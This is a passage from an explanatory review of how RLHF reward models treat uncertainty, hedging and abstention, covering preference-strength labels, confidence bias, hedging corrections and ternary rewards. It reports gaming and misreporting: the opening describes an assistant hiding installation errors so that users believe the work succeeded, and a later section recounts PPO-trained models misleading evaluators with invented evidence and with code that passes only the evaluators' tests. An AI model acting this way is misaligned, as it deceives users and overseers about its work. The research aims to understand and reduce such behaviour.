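In the paper's example of inflation, an assistant installs software and can hide error messages from the user. If the user tends to assume that a clean log means the installation went well, training favours hiding the errors. Scott Emmons, who worked on the paper, gave household examples of both faults in an interview with Filan, *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*. A child who is told to clean the house but wants to go and play may sweep the dirt under the couch, or may carry the broom through the living room only because the parents are there to see it.

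A confident wrong date that a rater doesn't check is an example of inflation. In question answering, the equivalent of the broom might be a correct answer padded with sources and working that the user didn't want. Emmons stressed that the definition doesn't describe the system's reasoning. Trial and error can lead a model to guess confidently even if it has no representation of what its raters believe.

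The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons and raters whose choices follow the Bradley–Terry pattern given what they believe. Lang and colleagues regard this as optimistic because real raters are less regular. A developer who knows how evaluators interpret what they see can correct the reward model to account for it. In four small simulated cases, ordinary RLHF never found the best policy, while RLHF with this correction found it in three. In the fourth, a successful installation looked the same to the user whether or not the assistant had been set to hide errors, so no amount of feedback could distinguish the two settings.

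Both results carry over to factual questions. If a developer knows that raters catch half of the wrong answers, perhaps from testing them with known errors, the developer can convert an average score of 0 for wrong answers back to −1. But if raters can't tell right answers from wrong ones on some subject, their feedback gives only an average over right and wrong answers, and nobody can recover the separate values from it.

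### Whether comparisons can recover sizes after all

A good reply to the argument about gaps is that disagreement between raters can show how far apart two options are in value, because people make more mistakes when the options are close. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows what different kinds of feedback can reveal with unlimited data. Comparisons without noise reveal little beyond the order of the options. But if raters err exactly as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, the share who choose each option gives the difference in value between them, so noisy comparisons are more informative than perfect ones. Those differences would be enough to determine the threshold.

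Skalse and colleagues add that this depends "very heavily" on the precise form of the noise and on infinite data. With finite data, the threshold is uncertain. If 60 out of 100 raters prefer an abstention to a wrong answer, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 50% to 70%. With the other gap held at 2.197, the threshold could be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.27. Whitfill and Slocum point out that real datasets usually have a single comparison for each pair. However, a reward model can pool thousands of similar questions, which would narrow the range a good deal.

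More data can't show how much worse one answer is than another unless raters disagree less as the stakes rise. With factual errors, disagreement depends mostly on how easy the error is to notice and on whether raters think any answer is better than none. A slightly wrong drug dose may be both the most harmful mistake in a dataset and the one the fewest raters notice.

Whitfill and Slocum offer some direct evidence against Bradley–Terry, from data in which people put amounts of money on improvements. The amounts cluster more tightly than the logistic curve they say Bradley–Terry implies. This evidence isn't very strong, because Bradley–Terry assumes a logistic curve for the noise in judging any one pair and assumes nothing about how true differences vary across pairs. Whitfill and Slocum also found that a model trained on the amounts predicted held-out amounts with 56% less squared error than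 one trained on choices alone, though some of that advantage may come from having learned the right units.

Comparisons between gambles are a more promising way to learn the size of a preference. A rater could choose between a model that says "I don't know" and one that answers and is right 70% of the time. A rater who prefers the abstention in that case but prefers the answer at 90% has a threshold between 0.7 and 0.9. At the threshold, the rater is indifferent because pc + (1 − p)w equals a. If each question halves the remaining range, seven consistent choices locate the threshold to within one percentage point. Skalse and colleagues show that choices between lotteries determine total reward up to a scale factor and an added constant, neither of which affects the threshold. This extends an old result of von Neumann and Morgenstern to reward learning.

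Comparisons might teach a model when to abstain if raters chose between gambles with stated odds. Ordinary preference pairs can't, because each side is one finished answer with no stated chance of being wrong. An unsure rater does face a kind of gamble when choosing between "1869" and "I don't know", but the odds are the rater's own and aren't recorded. Learning from explicit gambles also relies on people weighing probabilities consistently, which they often don't. Whitfill and Slocum mention these gambles only as an idea for future work.

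### Asking people how much better

A more direct approach is to have raters say how much they prefer an answer. Meta did this for Llama 2 in 2023. As Afsharrad and colleagues recount, its raters labelled the preferred answer "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better", and one version of the training turned these labels into margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}} - m).$$

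With a margin m of 3, an answer that leads by 3 has the same loss, 0.69, as a tie without a margin. Suppose raters call a right answer slightly better than an abstention, and an abstention significantly better than a wrong answer. If the gaps equal their margins of 1 and 3, the threshold is 0.75. But the loss keeps falling as the gaps grow past their margins, so training on unanimous labels still widens them. If both gaps exceed their margins by 2, the threshold is 0.63, and if both exceed them by 10, it is 0.54.

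Other developers used the labels differently. The HelpSteer2 project multiplied the loss by 3, 2 or 1, which gives strong preferences more weight in training but still sets no finite target for the gap when labels are unanimous. Gunter and colleagues treated each label as a probability, from 0.95 for the strongest preference to 0.65 for the weakest. This fixes the gaps at 2.94 for the strongest and 0.62 for the weakest. Two such gaps can produce a threshold of at most 0.83, so a developer who wanted a medical model to answer only when 95% sure couldn't express that with these labels. In all three methods, the developers chose the numbers by hand.

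In Afsharrad and colleagues' model, the gap between two answers' scores, plus some logistic noise, falls into one of several bands, each corresponding to a label. The edges of the bands are learned from the data along with the scores, instead of being set by hand. They trained reward models on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, which have seven levels running from "significantly worse" through "about equal" to "significantly better". Across three base models and two benchmarks, their best version beat all three hand-tuned methods in seven of twelve comparisons of average score. Its largest lead was 84.3% against 80.2%, and in one comparison it trailed by nearly four points.

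Those benchmarks check only whether a reward model scores the better answer higher, not whether the gap between the two scores is the right size. In one of the paper's tests, shifting every label by one level left average accuracy between 80.8% and 84.6%, which suggests that accuracy hardly depends on the size of the gap. A more relevant test is whether the model predicts the level that a person chose. On 448 held-out pairs, it predicted the exact level 29.7% of the time and came within one level 72.5% of the time. The best results from adding bands to an already trained reward model were 16.1% and 48.7%. The researchers also report that when their model ranked a pair wrongly, the average gap was 0.5 points, compared with 3.8 for ordinary Bradley–Terry. Part of that difference may be due to scale, since their regularisation keeps the scores small.

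Even perfect graded labels only narrow the range of possible thresholds. If every rater calls a right answer slightly better than an abstention, and an abstention significantly better than a wrong answer, then the second gap is larger and the threshold is above 0.5, but it could be 0.6 or 0.95. To get a definite number, the model again has to use how much raters disagree. The "about equal" label is also ambiguous, because Afsharrad and colleagues let it cover both answers that seem equally good and cases where the rater isn't sure which is better. A rater who thinks a wrong date is no worse than no date would give the same label as one who can't tell whether the date is wrong.

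Numerical ratings avoid the bands but bring other problems. Casper and colleagues report that people calibrate them poorly, find them more tiring than comparisons, and give different scores depending on the order in which they see the answers. Whitfill and Slocum add that points on a rating scale have no fixed meaning, so an answer rated 5 out of 5 isn't five times as good as one rated 1.

### Putting a price on the difference

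Whitfill and Slocum therefore asked people how much they would pay to replace one answer with the other. Five labellers priced more than 25,000 pairs, taken from Chatbot Arena (a site where users compare chatbots) and a dataset published by Anthropic. Labellers said it took roughly 6–10% longer than a plain comparison. The reward model then learns to match the amounts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \big(r_{\text{better}} - r_{\text{worse}} - \text{amount}\big)^2.$$

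This loss has a definite minimum, so the gaps no longer grow without bound or depend on disagreement. If people would pay $1 to turn "I don't know" into the right answer, and $4 to turn a wrong answer into "I don't know", the threshold is 4/5. No money changed hands, and people tend to overstate what they would pay in such cases, but the threshold stays the same if they overstate every amount by the same factor.

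They compared DPO with a version of it that uses the amounts. In the simplest test, labellers gave feedback on three prompts and then said which of two models they preferred overall. Training on amounts favoured the preferred model in 90.3% of 401 cases, and ordinary DPO did so in 83.3%. In a second test, a reward model stood in for people, and using its numerical scores led to a mean reward 50% higher than using only its choices. The third test used the human data and ordinary chatbot training:

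| Measure | DPO on choices | DPO on amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred response, all pairs counted equally | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Preferred response, pairs weighted by amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Preferred response, differences of substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Preferred response, differences of style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The pattern fits the theory. The model trained on amounts was right about as often overall, but it did better on the pairs that people cared about and worse on style. The gains with human data are small, and the last row shows an improvement of only two points from a low base. None of these tests measured whether a model abstained at the right times, so the case for using prices to set an answer threshold is still mostly mathematical.

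Asking labellers for prices doesn't help with missed errors either. A labeller who doesn't notice that 1859 is the wrong year will offer nothing to have it corrected, and that zero lowers the average price put on a mistake, just as a missed error did before. But an answer key can find the mistakes, and people can then put a price on each one.

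## How raters and reward models treat expressions of uncertainty

Most of the reward models that researchers have tested give an answer a lower score when it expresses doubt, often even when the answer is wrong. This consistent penalty would not appear if preference pairs merely lacked detail about hedging. Policy optimisation then trains the language model to hedge less, however likely its answers are to be wrong.

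### Hedges in preference data

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, looked for the source of this tendency in the data. To list the phrases that models use to express certainty or uncertainty, they first put 284 multiple-choice questions to nine models from the GPT, LLaMA-2 and Claude families. They used 49 different instructions, most of which asked the model to express its certainty. They then wrote text-matching patterns for the phrases in the replies and checked random samples of the matches by hand. After six rounds, the patterns were more than 90% accurate. The list had 105 *weakeners*, such as "I'm not sure, maybe it's", and 76 *strengtheners*, such as "I'm 100% certain". An answer with neither is a *plain statement*.

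They then searched for these phrases in the four datasets used to train a public reward model from OpenAssistant, an open-source project. The datasets cover web-search answers, summaries, synthetic instructions and Anthropic's data on helpfulness and harmlessness.

| Phrase | Share of chosen texts | Share of rejected texts |
|---|---|---|
| Weakener | 4.47% | 5.02% |
| Strengthener | 2.72% | 2.95% |

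Raters chose texts with weakeners (expressions of uncertainty) 9% less often than plain texts and 8% less often than texts with strengtheners (expressions of certainty). They also chose plain texts slightly more often than texts with strengtheners. The effect of weakeners is small. Raters preferred about 47% of the texts containing a weakener to the other text in the pair, compared with the 50% expected if weakeners had no effect.

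The reward model trained on this data has a much larger bias. Zhou and colleagues used it to score replies to questions of the form "What is the capital of X?". Plain statements averaged 4.03, strengtheners 0.82 and weakeners −1.86. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the 5.9-point gap between plain statements and weakeners means that raters would choose the plain statement 99.7% of the time, far more often than in the data. One possible reason is that the replies were only opening phrases such as "I think it's", with no capital named, and the model had probably seen few such fragments in training. The order of the scores agrees with the data, but their size may not mean much.

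Neither result controls for correctness. The fragments contained no answer that could be right or wrong, and raters may have rejected some hedged texts because they were wrong. In the nine models' own replies, answers with weakeners were right 32% of the time and answers with strengtheners were right 53% of the time. Guessing would give 25%.

Zhou and colleagues also compared three GPT-3 models from successive stages of training. The pretrained and fine-tuned models used more weakeners than strengtheners, while the RLHF model used more strengtheners. This fits the idea that preference training causes the change, although released models can differ in other ways. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), an overview of how models put confidence into words, also looks for biases in pretraining text and in the demonstrations used for fine-tuning.

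### How people read an answer without a hedge

In an experiment by Zhou and colleagues, people treated a plain answer as nearly as reliable as one that explicitly claimed certainty, so removing a hedge matters more than it would if readers took a plain statement as neutral. The 25 participants saw questions about obscure capital cities and the opening words of an AI system's reply, then decided whether to rely on the answer or look it up later. They relied on it 89% of the time after a strengthener, 86% after a plain statement, 64% after "I'm fairly certain it's" and 10% after a weakener.

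Further groups of 25 played 50 rounds with feedback. They gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost one for relying on a wrong answer and scored nothing for looking the answer up. When the system's hedges matched its mistakes, players made the right decision 97% of the time. When the system instead gave five wrong answers with strengtheners during the first 20 rounds, players decided correctly 76% of the time in those rounds and only 86% in the remaining 30, even though the phrases had become fully reliable. Players who saw five right answers hedged did worse at first (66%) but recovered to 98%.

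Misplaced confidence thus did more lasting harm than needless hedging, whose effects were temporary. The groups were small, and all participants were in the United States. The researchers also dropped the lowest-scoring fifth to exclude careless participants, which probably makes people look better at using hedges than they are.

### Scoring the same answer at two levels of confidence

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, separated confidence from the quality of the answer. They took RewardBench, a collection of preference pairs for testing reward models, and added an instruction to state confidence from 0 to 10. They then attached random confidence scores to the existing answers, from 7 to 10 for high confidence and from 0 to 3 for low. This gave them four tests:

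| Test | One side | Other side |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | Chosen answer | Rejected answer |
| Confidence reversed | Chosen answer, low confidence | Rejected answer, high confidence |
| Chosen answer twice | Chosen answer, high confidence | Same answer, low confidence |
| Rejected answer twice | Rejected answer, high confidence | Same answer, low confidence |

The tests used ArmoRM, a reward model of the kind used with PPO, and a Tülu 2 model trained with DPO, which can also score answers. When the answers had no confidence scores, both models usually ranked the chosen answer above the rejected one. When the chosen answer had a low confidence score and the rejected answer a high one, they ranked the rejected answer first much more often. When the two answers were identical, both models consistently scored the more confident version higher.

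A developer would want that result for the chosen answers, but not for the rejected ones. The answer text is the same on both sides, and "Confidence: 2" is as long as "Confidence: 9", so correctness, style and length can't explain the difference.

Language models trained with such rewards also expressed more confidence. Leng and colleagues tested two RLHF models, one trained with PPO and one with DPO, on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, and compared each with the fine-tuned model that preceded it. The earlier models gave a range of confidence scores, while the RLHF models mostly gave scores near the top of the scale.

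Greater confidence did not always worsen calibration. When the researchers trained their own models and asked for answers without reasoning, ordinary PPO raised Mistral-7B's calibration error on five of six datasets but lowered Llama3-8B's on four of six. Llama3-8B had also become more accurate on those four, so its high confidence was closer to its actual accuracy.

Stronger evidence comes from a version of PPO in which some training prompts asked for a confidence score and the ordinary reward model graded the whole reply. On SciQ, a set of science exam questions, the AUROC of Llama3-8B's confidence scores fell from 0.61 before PPO to 0.50 after it, which is no better than chance.

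### Correcting the reward model or the reward

Leng and colleagues proposed two repairs, neither of which needs an answer key. The first, PPO-M, gives an existing reward model some extra training before PPO starts. Each training example contains a chosen answer and a rejected answer, each with a high and a low confidence score. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r_{\text{chosen, high}} - r_{\text{chosen, low}}\big) - \log \sigma\big(r_{\text{rejected, low}} - r_{\text{rejected, high}}\big).$$

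The first term trains the reward model to score a chosen answer higher when it comes with high confidence than when it comes with low confidence. The second does the opposite for rejected answers. The researchers drew the examples from twelve public datasets, aiming for about 2,500 from each. Where the datasets gave quality scores, they kept only pairs whose scores differed widely. In some mathematics pairs, for instance, both answers reach the same correct result, and training on those would have taught the reward model to favour low confidence in a rejected answer that was right.

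This loss still uses "chosen" as a stand-in for "right", so if both answers in a pair are wrong, it trains the reward model to favour high confidence in the chosen one.

The second repair, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone and changes how PPO uses it. It removes the confidence statement from the reply, scores what is left, and compares that score, r̂, with a running average of recent scores, Δ. After each batch, the new average is 0.1 times the batch's mean score plus 0.9 times the old average. The reward is

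$$r = \hat r + w\,(\hat r - \Delta)(s - 0.5),$$

where s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1 and w is 2. If the running average is 2, the rewards are:

| Score of the answer alone | Confidence 0 | Confidence 5 | Confidence 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Stating higher confidence raises the reward for above-average answers and lowers it for the rest. Because the reward is linear in the stated confidence s, a model maximizes its expected reward by stating 10 when its answer's expected score is above average and 0 otherwise. Even with a perfect reward model, stating 7 to express 70% confidence would never be the best choice.

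The running average causes another problem, because it compares scores across prompts, and Bradley–Terry scores are comparable only within one.

Both methods nevertheless reduced calibration error. These are the results for Llama3-8B when it answered directly:

| Training | SciQ error | SciQ AUROC | SciQ accuracy | CommonsenseQA error | CommonsenseQA AUROC | CommonsenseQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
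| Fine-tuning only | 0.093 | 0.61 | 87.3% | 0.208 | 0.59 | 71.8% |
| PPO | 0.068 | 0.65 | 91.1% | 0.173 | 0.58 | 76.4% |
| PPO with confidence prompts | 0.096 | 0.50 | 90.4% | 0.222 | 0.51 | 77.5% |
| PPO-M | 0.027 | 0.61 | 89.8% | 0.121 | 0.56 | 77.1% |
| PPO-C | 0.032 | 0.59 | 90.6% | 0.046 | 0.58 | 77.0% |

In this setting, PPO-M and PPO-C both had a lower calibration error than ordinary PPO on all six datasets. Their gains in AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, were less consistent. PPO-M had a higher AUROC than ordinary PPO on only three datasets and PPO-C on four, which suggests that part of the improvement in calibration came from stating lower confidence for right and wrong answers alike. The PPO-C model was still badly overconfident on grade-school mathematics problems answered without working, where it was right about 10% of the time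 and had a calibration error of 0.80.

Neither PPO-M nor PPO-C reduced general ability much. On MT-Bench, which grades conversations out of 10, Llama3-8B scored 8.00 with PPO, 8.05 with PPO-M and 7.87 with PPO-C. On the harder Arena-Hard benchmark, the scores were 14.6, 14.1 and 13.7. Leng and colleagues found that MT-Bench scores fell as they added the same confidence instruction to more of the training prompts, so they used it in only a quarter of the single-turn ones.

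They also added the PPO-M loss to DPO. For Mistral-7B answering directly, this cut the calibration error on CommonsenseQA from 0.177 to 0.051. Ordinary DPO on the same extra pairs, without confidence scores, reduced it to 0.116, so about half of the improvement came from the additional data.

### Reward models since 2024

These studies tested models from 2024 or earlier, and developers have since built much more accurate reward models. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested four newer ones, including the leader on the RewardBench 2 benchmark, along with the OpenAssistant model that Zhou and colleagues had used. For each question they wrote a right answer (C) and a wrong one (I), in a plain version ("The answer is ...") and a hedged version ("I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is ..."). They argued that a reward model that is capable at the task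 should rank the four as follows:

$$r(C) \ge r(C + \text{hedge}) \ge r(I + \text{hedge}) \ge r(I).$$

Hedging a right answer made the reward models rank it below the plain wrong answer much more often, lowering their accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points. The table shows this drop for each model, averaged over four sets of questions. It also shows how often a hedged wrong answer outscored the same answer stated plainly on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. "After" refers to a correction that Fein and colleagues devised.

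| Reward model | Accuracy drop, before | After | Hedged wrong answer wins, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 9.4 points | −3.6 | 37.6% | 48.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 30.6 | −1.5 | 2.9% | 82.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.1 | 1.8 | 6.1% | 69.7% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 22.6 | 0.5 | 28.3% | 80.4% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 27.1 | 0.8 | 2.4% | 47.1% |

The bias has therefore persisted, and the newer models show more of it than the old one. Comparing accuracy drops is a little unfair, because the OpenAssistant model was near chance at telling right answers from wrong ones and had less accuracy to lose. But it also showed the least bias on wrong answers in this table, where that explanation doesn't apply. The AllenAI model was an exception on one of the other question sets, where it scored the hedged wrong answer higher 62.6% of the time.

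The treatment of wrong answers determines whether hedging can pay at all. A language model whose answer has probability p of being right gains from hedging when

$$p\,\big[r(C) - r(C + \text{hedge})\big] < (1 - p)\,\big[r(I + \text{hedge}) - r(I)\big].$$

The left side is the expected loss from hedging a right answer, and the right side is the expected gain from hedging a wrong one. Under the ideal ordering, hedging raises the expected reward when p is below a threshold, as abstaining does. If the reward model also scores unhedged wrong answers above hedged wrong ones, the right side is negative, and the language model maximizes its expected reward by never hedging, even when its answer is almost certainly wrong.

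### Removing the hedging direction

Fein and colleagues corrected the reward models without retraining them. A reward model calculates its score from its final hidden state, a long list of numbers. The researchers averaged the hidden states for hedged answers, did the same for the plain versions, and subtracted one average from the other. Scaled to length 1, the difference gives a direction p that stands for hedging. They then removed that direction from the hidden state h of every new answer before the model calculated its score:

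$$h_{\text{new}} = h - \alpha\,(p \cdot h)\,p.$$

With α set to 1, this removes the whole component along p. The accuracy drop almost disappeared, and accuracy on RewardBench 2 changed by at most 0.6 points in the four newer models.

Hedging still affected the corrected models' scores. On MMLU questions where Skywork-Llama-8B ranked the right answer first, it scored the plain version of that answer above the hedged one 65.4% of the time, compared with 33.7% where it ranked the right answer lower. Before the correction, these figures were 99.7% and 98.6%. The bias had obscured useful information about when a hedge was appropriate. That information reflects the reward model's knowledge, which may be more or less than that of the language model being trained.

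Even with the correction, the same reward model scored hedged wrong answers above plain ones slightly less than half the time on MMLU. A related correction, for stated confidence of "low", "medium" or "high", needed tuning for each model. At full strength, the correlation between the confidence level a model scored highest and the correctness of the answer rose from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B but fell from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-Llama-8B.

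Removing the hedging direction can also change the scale of the scores. In one of the Skywork models, the average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected answers on RewardBench 2 shrank from 20.2 to 5.2. A developer would then have to reduce the KL penalty, which would otherwise count for about four times as much relative to the reward. Fein and colleagues didn't train a language model on the corrected scores, so it's unknown whether doing so would make a model hedge at better times.

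### Whether it is reasonable to prefer direct answers

Raters can have good reasons for marking hedges down. Someone who asks when the Suez Canal opened is better served by "1869" than by "I'm not entirely sure, but I think it was 1869", and the ideal ordering that Fein and colleagues proposed also ranks the plain correct answer above the hedged one. Many hedges are also padding, so a rater who ignores them or finds them tedious loses little information. *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (2025) reports that models don't keep a consistent ranking of such phrases across datasets, so a phrase that goes with high accuracy on one set of questions may go with low accuracy on another.

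This could account for the small differences that Zhou and colleagues found in preference data, but not for the results of tests on identical wrong answers, where the direct reply is no more accurate. Extra length may explain part of the penalty that Fein and colleagues measured, because their hedge added seven words and some newer reward models give long answers lower scores. It can't explain the results of Leng and colleagues, whose confident and unconfident versions were equally long.

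The controlled tests all measure reward models, however, so they don't show that people dislike a hedge on a wrong answer. A reward model could learn to penalise hedges from raters who pay no attention to them. Suppose raters reject wrong answers whether or not they are hedged, and the models that wrote the answers hedged more often when they were wrong, as those in Zhou and colleagues' study did. Hedged answers would then lose more often, and a reward model that couldn't check the facts would learn to treat a hedge as a sign of error and score it lower. Policy optimisation would then remove the hedges without correcting the errors. Under this explanation, the more informative a model's hedges are, the more strongly a reward model would learn to penalise them. Giving the reward model a way to check the answer would help, but training raters to be fairer to hedges would not.

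### Becoming more convincing without becoming more correct

Explicit hedges are not the only thing that affects how reliable an answer sounds. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether PPO makes wrong answers more persuasive in general. In one task, a Llama 2 model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it with two reward models, one fitted to human judgements of such arguments and one to general chatbot preferences. In the other task, a model wrote programs and earned a reward for passing the two easiest tests. People had 3 minutes to judge each answer and 10 to judge each program, and the researchers compared their verdicts with answer keys and full sets of tests.

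| Task and reward | Change in outputs people approved | Wrong outputs accepted before PPO | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed, and the last two columns control for any change by counting only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training. The evaluators appeared to try just as hard with the trained model, using the full three minutes on questions and spending slightly longer on its programs. The trained model's wrong answers were more consistent than before and used more believable invented evidence. Its wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test that the evaluators wrote.

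Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later examined the code and found serious problems with the question-answering task. The training program cut the stories so short that about 86–88% of the examples lacked enough information to settle the question, and it gave the reward models no stories. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, the model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

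They then reran the version with the general reward model. This time they gave both models the full stories, switched to Llama 3.1 and let it reason before answering, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories short again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, though its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. They repeated only one of the three experiments and did not rerun the human evaluation. They thought the problems probably did not account for most of the effect in the programming task, where roughly a third of the prompts were cut short.

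In a response published with the critique on LessWrong, the original researchers defended the design by arguing that many developers also have to shorten their inputs and that real evaluators can't check a long document for every answer. The second point has some merit because evaluators do miss errors, but cutting the stories also removed the evidence the language model needed. For most of the shortened stories, the best reply would have been "I don't know", but the task didn't allow it. The experiment therefore shows what can happen when a model has to argue for an answer even though neither it nor its judge can find the right one, which is not enough to show that ordinary RLHF makes models more misleading.

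Wen and colleagues also trained models with actual correctness as the reward. Those models became more accurate, and their wrong outputs misled people far less often.

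## Scoring right answers, abstentions and wrong answers separately

Instead of inferring from people's choices how bad a mistake is, a developer can decide and put a number on each outcome. Schulman proposed this in his 2023 talk, with different rewards for confident, hedged and uninformative answers. Where an answer key exists, no rater has to catch the errors. Here is an invented set of scores of that kind:

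| Reply | If the answer is right | If it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 1 | −3 |
| Hedged answer | 0.75 | −0.75 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 0 |

A model whose answer has probability p of being right scores 4p − 3 on average by answering plainly, 1.5p − 0.75 by hedging and 0 by abstaining. Abstaining is best when p is below 50%, hedging is best between 50% and 90%, and answering plainly is best above 90%. Training with these scores would teach each of the three models in the Suez example to give the reply that is best for it. A hedged right answer has to score less than a plain one, or the model would hedge every answer.

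The Decoder notes that some replies are misleading without being strictly wrong, which makes informativeness and correctness hard to measure. A grader would also have to decide whether "probably 1869" counts as a hedge. Most experiments avoid both problems by using short factual or mathematical questions and scoring each answer only as right, wrong or "I don't know".

### Announcing the penalty

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues blamed hallucination partly on the statistics of pretraining and partly on how developers grade models afterwards. Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. Answering therefore scores better on average than abstaining whenever the model has any chance of being right, and a developer who keeps whichever model scores highest will tend to keep one that guesses.

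One proposal is to penalise mistakes and state the penalty in the question. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, quote an instruction to answer only if confidence is above t, because a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points. With those rewards, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the model's chance of being right is above t. A mistake loses 1 point when t is 50%, 3 points at 75% and 9 points at 90%.

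The announcement matters because different uses need different thresholds. Someone doing a crossword may want a guess that is right a third of the time, while a pharmacist checking a dose would rather have no answer than a doubtful one. Training with one fixed penalty gives both the same model. Kalai and colleagues mainly wanted to change benchmarks, whereas *I-CALM* (2026) applies the idea to an already trained model by announcing the payoffs in the prompt, without further training.

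### Rewards of +1, 0 and −1

The simplest way to train with such scores is to use a fixed penalty for wrong answers. In *TruthRL*, a project of the University of Virginia and Meta, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. With these scores, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the model is more than 50% likely to be right. The researchers trained with GRPO and compared this *ternary* reward with a *binary* one that gave −1 for abstaining as well as for a wrong answer.

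GRPO judges each reply against the others in its group, so the two rewards treat abstentions very differently. These are the advantages for three invented groups of eight replies:

| Group | Reward | Right | "I don't know" | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 right, 3 abstaining, 3 wrong | Binary | 1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| 2 right, 3 abstaining, 3 wrong | Ternary | 1.44 | 0.16 | −1.12 |
| 3 abstaining, 5 wrong | Binary | – | 0 | 0 |
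| 3 abstaining, 5 wrong | Ternary | – | 1.29 | −0.77 |
| 5 right, 3 abstaining | Either | 0.77 | −1.29 | – |

Under the binary reward, an abstention and a hallucination always have the same advantage. In a group with only these two, both get an advantage of 0 and the model learns nothing. Under the ternary reward, the same group pushes the model towards abstaining, while a group of right answers and abstentions pushes it towards answering. When Wei and colleagues trained with this reward, abstentions became more common in groups with no right answer and less common in groups with at least one. With the binary reward, abstentions soon fell almost to zero.

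Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B were trained on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested on CRAG, Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MuSiQue. Questions in the last two require several facts per answer. The models were tested both with retrieved documents and from memory alone. The prompt always told them to say "I don't know" if they were uncertain, and a larger Llama model compared their answers with the reference answers.

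The comparison included two earlier methods for finding the limits of the model's knowledge. Wei and colleagues' version of R-Tuning samples 256 answers to each training question, and if none is right, it makes "I don't know" the target for supervised training. *Reinforcement learning from knowledge feedback* (RLKF), which Xu and colleagues introduced in 2024, identifies questions outside the model's knowledge and rewards abstaining on them. The table gives Qwen's averages over the four test sets without retrieval. The last two columns can be calculated from the others.

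| Method | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Share of answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting only | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% | 27% |
| RLHF on preferences | 21.8% | 62.5% | 15.7% | 26% |
| RLKF | 16.5% | 39.1% | 44.4% | 30% |
| R-Tuning | 9.8% | 11.3% | 78.9% | 46% |
| Binary reward | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% | 29% |
| Ternary reward | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% | 59% |

Preference-based RLHF gave about the same results as prompting. RLKF made the model abstain far more often, but the answers it still gave were hardly more reliable, so it was not choosing well which answers to withhold. R-Tuning produced slightly fewer wrong answers than the ternary reward, but only about half as many right ones.

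The ternary reward also reduced the number of right answers. Per hundred questions, Qwen gave about 4 fewer right answers than with prompting alone and 10 fewer than with the binary reward, but it also gave 48 and 58 fewer wrong ones. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses one, Qwen scores much higher with the ternary reward than with either alternative. The loss of right answers was smaller for Llama, which fell from 32.1% with prompting to 31.0%. It was larger on the hardest questions, those in MuSiQue, where Qwen fell from 7.9% to 3.6%. A user who can easily check answers might prefer the binary model, which is right more often than any other in the table.

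The averages also don't show that, under the reward, the trained Qwen model would have scored higher on two datasets by abstaining on every question. It got 23.5% right and 25.0% wrong on Natural Questions, and 3.6% right and 5.3% wrong on MuSiQue.

Wei and colleagues tested a variant that took account of what the model knew, giving +1 for abstaining on any question the model had failed in all 256 earlier attempts. This improved results with the binary reward but made them slightly worse with the ternary one. They attribute the decline to the model's knowledge changing during training while the labels stayed fixed, which supports the argument that reinforcement learning has an advantage in timing.

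A further experiment compared the ternary reward with DPO on preference pairs, using Llama with retrieved documents. The pairs preferred "I don't know" to a wrong answer on questions Llama had failed in all 256 attempts, and a right answer to a wrong one on the rest. DPO on these pairs left 51.1% of answers wrong. Rebuilding the pairs from the newest model and training again lowered this to 31.7% after three rounds, but a fourth round raised it to 42.8%. Training with the ternary reward left 18.8% wrong. DPO may have done badly partly because the pairs favored abstaining only when the chance of a right answer was close to zero.

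### The grader has to recognise right answers

When a simple rule-based check replaced the model that graded answers, wrong answers on CRAG fell to 3.6%, but Wei and colleagues' overall score also fell, to −3.6. That score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, so the trained model was getting almost no questions right.

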